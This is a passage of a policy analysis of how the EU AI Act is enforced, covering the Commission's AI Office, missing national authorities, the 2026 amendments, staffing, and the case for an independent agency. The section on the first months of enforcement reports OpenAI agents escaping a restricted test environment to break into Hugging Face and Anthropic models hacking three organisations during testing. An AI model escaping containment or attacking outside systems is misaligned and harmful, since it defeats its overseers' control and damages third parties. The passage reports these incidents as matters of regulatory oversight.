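Under Article 75, the Commission's AI Office can supervise an AI system as well as the model it is based on if the same company develops both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority. In other cases, national authorities remain responsible for the system but can ask the office for help.

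In the earlier example, an Austrian company sold a program for ranking job applications, and the Belgian authority wanted to ban it. Under the final Act, Belgium would still open the case, and if Portugal objected to the ban, the Commission would still make the decision. The Commission's normal deadline is now six months, halfway between Parliament's three and the Council's nine. If the Austrian program runs on an American company's model and the Belgian inspectors cannot get the information they need about that model, they can ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain it. The office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

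### Did Parliament lose?

The table compares Parliament's position of June 2023 with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Subject | What Parliament asked for | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | A separate EU body | None; the office is part of the Commission |
| Independence | A board of national regulators and a director free from government instructions | An office under a Commission department's management plan |
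| Advisory forum | At least four meetings a year | At least two, with members whom the Commission appoints |
| National authority | One supervisory authority per country | One or more authorities, with a single point of contact |
| Joint investigations | National authorities investigate and the office coordinates | The Commission can also propose investigations and take part |
| Oversight of models | The office monitors; national authorities fine | The Commission investigates and fines |

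Parliament clearly lost on the first two rows. It also failed to secure a right to go to court when a national authority ignores a complaint. According to the Council of the EU's October note, member states considered this right unnecessary because national law already provided it. The Act kept a right to complain, but people whose complaints are ignored have to rely on national law. For most AI systems, the Council got the arrangement it had wanted since 2022. Researchers cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still consider decentralised enforcement the dominant pattern in the Act.

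The Commission can, however, demand documents from a model developer, order changes to a model and impose fines. The AI Office that Parliament had asked for would have had none of these powers, so the outcome was not simply a defeat for Parliament.

Parliament deserves part of the credit for the stronger powers. It had insisted on binding duties for foundation models, and the Presidency justified central enforcement by the need to supervise these new rules. Parliament also gained some control over how the rules are updated. The Presidency had wanted the Commission to update the computing threshold through implementing acts, which national governments oversee. The final Act instead uses delegated acts, which Parliament can veto.

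The Commission gained more than any other institution. In 2021 it had not proposed any power for itself to open a case against an AI company, but by 2024 it was the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models. However, the AI Office does not have the independence that Parliament had wanted. It works for a department that has aims besides enforcement, and the Commission's slides of January 2024 include "promoting AI innovation" among the office's own tasks.

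## Would an independent agency have enforced the Act better than the arrangement that was chosen?

An independent agency would probably not have enforced the Act much better so far. The biggest weaknesses in enforcement by December 2026 were missing national authorities and a shortage of technical staff, and an agency would have suffered from both. It might have been freer to act against companies when the Commission had political reasons to hold back. But the Commission has only been able to enforce the rules on model developers since August 2026, which is too short a time to judge.

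The case for an agency is that it would be more independent of the Commission, whose leaders also have to think about trade and competitiveness. It would also have its own budget and could apply one interpretation of the law in all 27 countries. The case against is that a new body costs money and takes years to set up, that a board of national authorities could keep it weak, and that EU law limits how much discretion an agency can have.

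The answer depends largely on what powers the agency would have had. The AI Office that Parliament proposed in June 2023 could not have fined anyone. An agency that inspects and fines AI companies, as the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) does with credit rating agencies, would have been a much bigger step, and neither Parliament nor the Council proposed one in 2023.

### The missing national authorities

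Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In March 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for Parliament's research service, found only eight of 27 national contact points on the European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The list marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

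The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, keeps a more detailed count. On 17 June 2026 it found that nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither. Germany was in the middle group because its bill had not yet passed parliament. Four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) had no entry on the Commission's list in the spring, so the official figure was probably somewhat out of date.

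Even a country that has passed a law may not be ready to enforce it. Denmark's law took effect in August 2025 and names the Agency for Digital Government as coordinating authority. Yet *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (6 August 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the country had still not appointed a national supervisor. The headline is about a missing route for complaints, so the article may concern the transparency rules that had just begun to apply. These counts also cover only legal appointments, so they do not show which authorities have money or inspectors for AI.

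In the earlier example, the Belgian authority wanted to ban an Austrian company's hiring program. In June 2026, neither country had an authority that could have opened such a case. The lack of authorities did not yet matter legally for that program, because the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027.

Parliament's AI Office would not have made up for missing national authorities, because it would have relied on them to inspect and fine companies. Parliament's requirement of one supervisory authority per country might have made it easier for governments to choose, but the evidence for this is weak. Ireland designated 15 existing bodies, while Belgium, which expects its telecoms regulator to take the main role, had not designated any. The Commission can at least take a member state to court for missing the designation deadline, which an agency could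 not do.

Parliament's text would have made more difference to the independence of national authorities. Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, who would have struggled to meet Parliament's requirement that supervisors take no instructions. But the EU could have adopted that requirement without creating a central body.

Uneven interpretation of the Act is still mostly a prediction. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* warns of regulatory fragmentation, though its count presumably includes the many existing inspectors for particular products and sectors. An agency with binding powers could have settled disagreements between authorities, but in February 2023 MEPs handed most of these disputes back to the Commission.

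### The amendments of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. It would end national authorities' supervision of some AI systems. The 2024 Act already let the Commission's AI Office supervise systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. As Marcelin describes it, the proposal kept those systems under the Office and added AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers.

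Governments negotiated the text through the winter, and the Council of the European Union (2026) was working on a second compromise by 18 February. Parliament and the Council then reached a provisional deal, which they usually date to 7 May, although A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 6 May. National ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July. The office's new powers over AI systems have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

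The new Article 75 makes the Commission's AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It also covers systems built on a model from another company in the provider's group, and systems that are themselves very large platforms or search engines.

| AI system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | Commission's AI Office |
| A tool built into a very large online platform | Commission's AI Office |
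| A hiring program that runs on another company's model | National authority |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, or in critical infrastructure such as power networks | National authority |
| AI that police forces, border authorities or banks provide, or that helps courts to administer justice | National authority |

The last two rows are exceptions to the same-company rule, so national authorities still supervise these systems even if one company developed both the system and the model. Most of the exceptions match what governments had protected in their 2022 general approach.

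The office's new powers also cover a company that uses an AI system, but only if the company belongs to the same corporate group as the system's provider. National authorities therefore still supervise an employer that screens applicants with ChatGPT, while the Commission supervises OpenAI as the provider.

The office now has stronger powers over its own group of systems than Parliament ever proposed for a central body. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can order access to a system, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose fines. If a company refuses to comply, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. The office must publish its decisions, and companies can challenge them before the EU's Court of Justice.

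The law also gives national authorities a few safeguards. The office must notify a country's authority before restricting a system on that country's market. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months with its plans or its reasons for doing nothing. If the office declines, the national authority cannot take the case itself. The arrangement therefore carries some of the GDPR's risk of a bottleneck, as would an agency with the same exclusive powers.

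Parliament approved amendments that keep the office inside the Commission instead of creating an independent body. They require the office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. In 2026, governments accepted direct Commission investigations of AI systems, which they had left out of their 2022 position. This suggests that they objected less to central enforcement than to losing control over their own police, banks and infrastructure.

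### Staff and money

The Commission's AI Office has taken a long time to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Two years later the Commission's website still put the figure at "more than 125". By early June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, put it at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, in a reply to an MEP (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

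The office's responsibilities grew in the meantime. MLex reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Commission planned to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement and a testing scheme for companies. On 31 July 2026, two days before the new powers applied, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people.

Britain has hired faster than the EU AI Office, though it has no comparable law to enforce. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. One person interviewed for the article attributed the Office's struggles to the difficulty of finding experts who hold European citizenship and are willing to move to Brussels. An EU agency would normally have hired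 under the same citizenship rule, and Parliament had also chosen Brussels for its proposed office.

Job security is another problem. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised posts in the office with initial one-year contracts, extendable to a total of six years. The amending regulation, which took effect the same month, calls in its preamble for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. A separate agency could have set its own hiring priorities, but EU agencies also rely heavily on temporary contracts.

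Having its own budget does not guarantee that an agency is well funded. Most EU agencies depend on a yearly contribution from the EU budget, which Parliament and the Council negotiate. ESMA also charges fees to the firms it supervises, but Parliament's negotiators opposed a similar levy on AI developers in 2023. The amended Act lets the Commission's AI Office recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules, but only after the office has found a breach, so this money cannot pay for the staff needed to look for one.

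### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. Mätzler's firm represents developers, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

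Two safety incidents gave the chosen arrangement an early test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the Commission had apparently not fined any model developer or announced a finding that one had broken the rules.

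Several people who had worked on the Act found this too timid. Brando Benifei, one of its two co-rapporteurs, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively. His remarks appear in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Axel Voss, who had led the Legal Affairs Committee's work on the Act and belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

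*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that attributes the slow start to the office's lack of staff and money and to unclear law. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI agents had escaped during a test. An agency would have faced the same exemption and probably a similar shortage of experts.

The New York Times also found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. This is the best available evidence for an agency, because the politicians weighing those risks also lead the institution that enforces the Act. But it is indirect, since the finding concerned AI policy in general and there is no public evidence that a commissioner has stopped or delayed a case. Four months without a fine is also normal for a regulator that has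 to hear the company first. Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator took almost three years to fine WhatsApp.

The Commission's supporters can argue that keeping the work in-house is practical because the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, under which it has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. But sharing a department has not been enough to coordinate the work. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk also summarises, sees the main remaining gap as institutional and wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments. Under the preamble to the amending regulation, officials can use information from one law's investigations under the other only if the company agrees. A separate agency would have added another barrier to coordination, but the existing one is already considerable.

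### Time, independence and the Meroni doctrine

The Commission's office could be set up faster than a new EU agency. It existed on paper within weeks of the January 2024 decision. By comparison, the Commission proposed an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, but the authority began work only in mid-2025 and will not directly supervise its first financial firms until 2028. An AI agency on that timetable would have missed the start of enforcement in August 2026. However, the Commission's office took two years to reach the size announced for its opening, so its speed advantage was smaller than it looks.

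The legal objection comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Meroni v High Authority*. The Court held that an EU institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body, but not wide discretion to make policy choices. Lawyers later applied this doctrine to EU agencies. The Court relaxed it in 2014, when it rejected a British challenge to ESMA's power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It accepted the power because the law set precise conditions for using it and courts could review ESMA's decisions.

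After that ruling, the doctrine would probably have allowed an AI agency to inspect companies and fine them under detailed criteria. Deciding whether a new model poses a systemic risk, or whether its developer has done enough to reduce that risk, leaves more room for judgement, so it would have been harder to delegate. The EU could have divided the work as it does for medicines, where an agency assesses a product and the Commission takes the final decision. The doctrine was a weak objection to Parliament's AI Office because the office's tasks were mostly advisory.

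A separate agency might also have been close to the Commission. Novelli and colleagues note that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department they regard as their "parent". The researchers prefer combining a department with agencies because they think this would balance the strengths and weaknesses of using either alone. The 2026 amendments instead concentrated more power in the department.

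Their argument also gives some support to central capacity of any kind. They expect a stronger EU administration to pull national bodies towards it, and think links between national and EU agencies would make enforcement more uniform. There is little sign of that pull yet, with so many national authorities missing. An agency governed by those authorities would have had the same difficulty, because in June 2026 six countries would have had nobody to send to its board.

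### Forum shopping

There is no useful evidence yet on whether companies choose a country for its lenient AI regulator. The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so companies have had little reason to compare national authorities. Delays in designating those authorities are a different problem, because a company benefits from a missing authority when it sells its systems in that country but gains little by moving its headquarters there.

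The 2026 amendments also prevent some of the companies most likely to seek a lenient national regulator from doing so. OpenAI cannot choose a friendlier one for ChatGPT, because no national authority is competent to supervise it as the provider. Companies that build on other developers' models remain under national supervision, and their behaviour once the high-risk rules apply will be the first real test of whether companies seek out lenient regulators.
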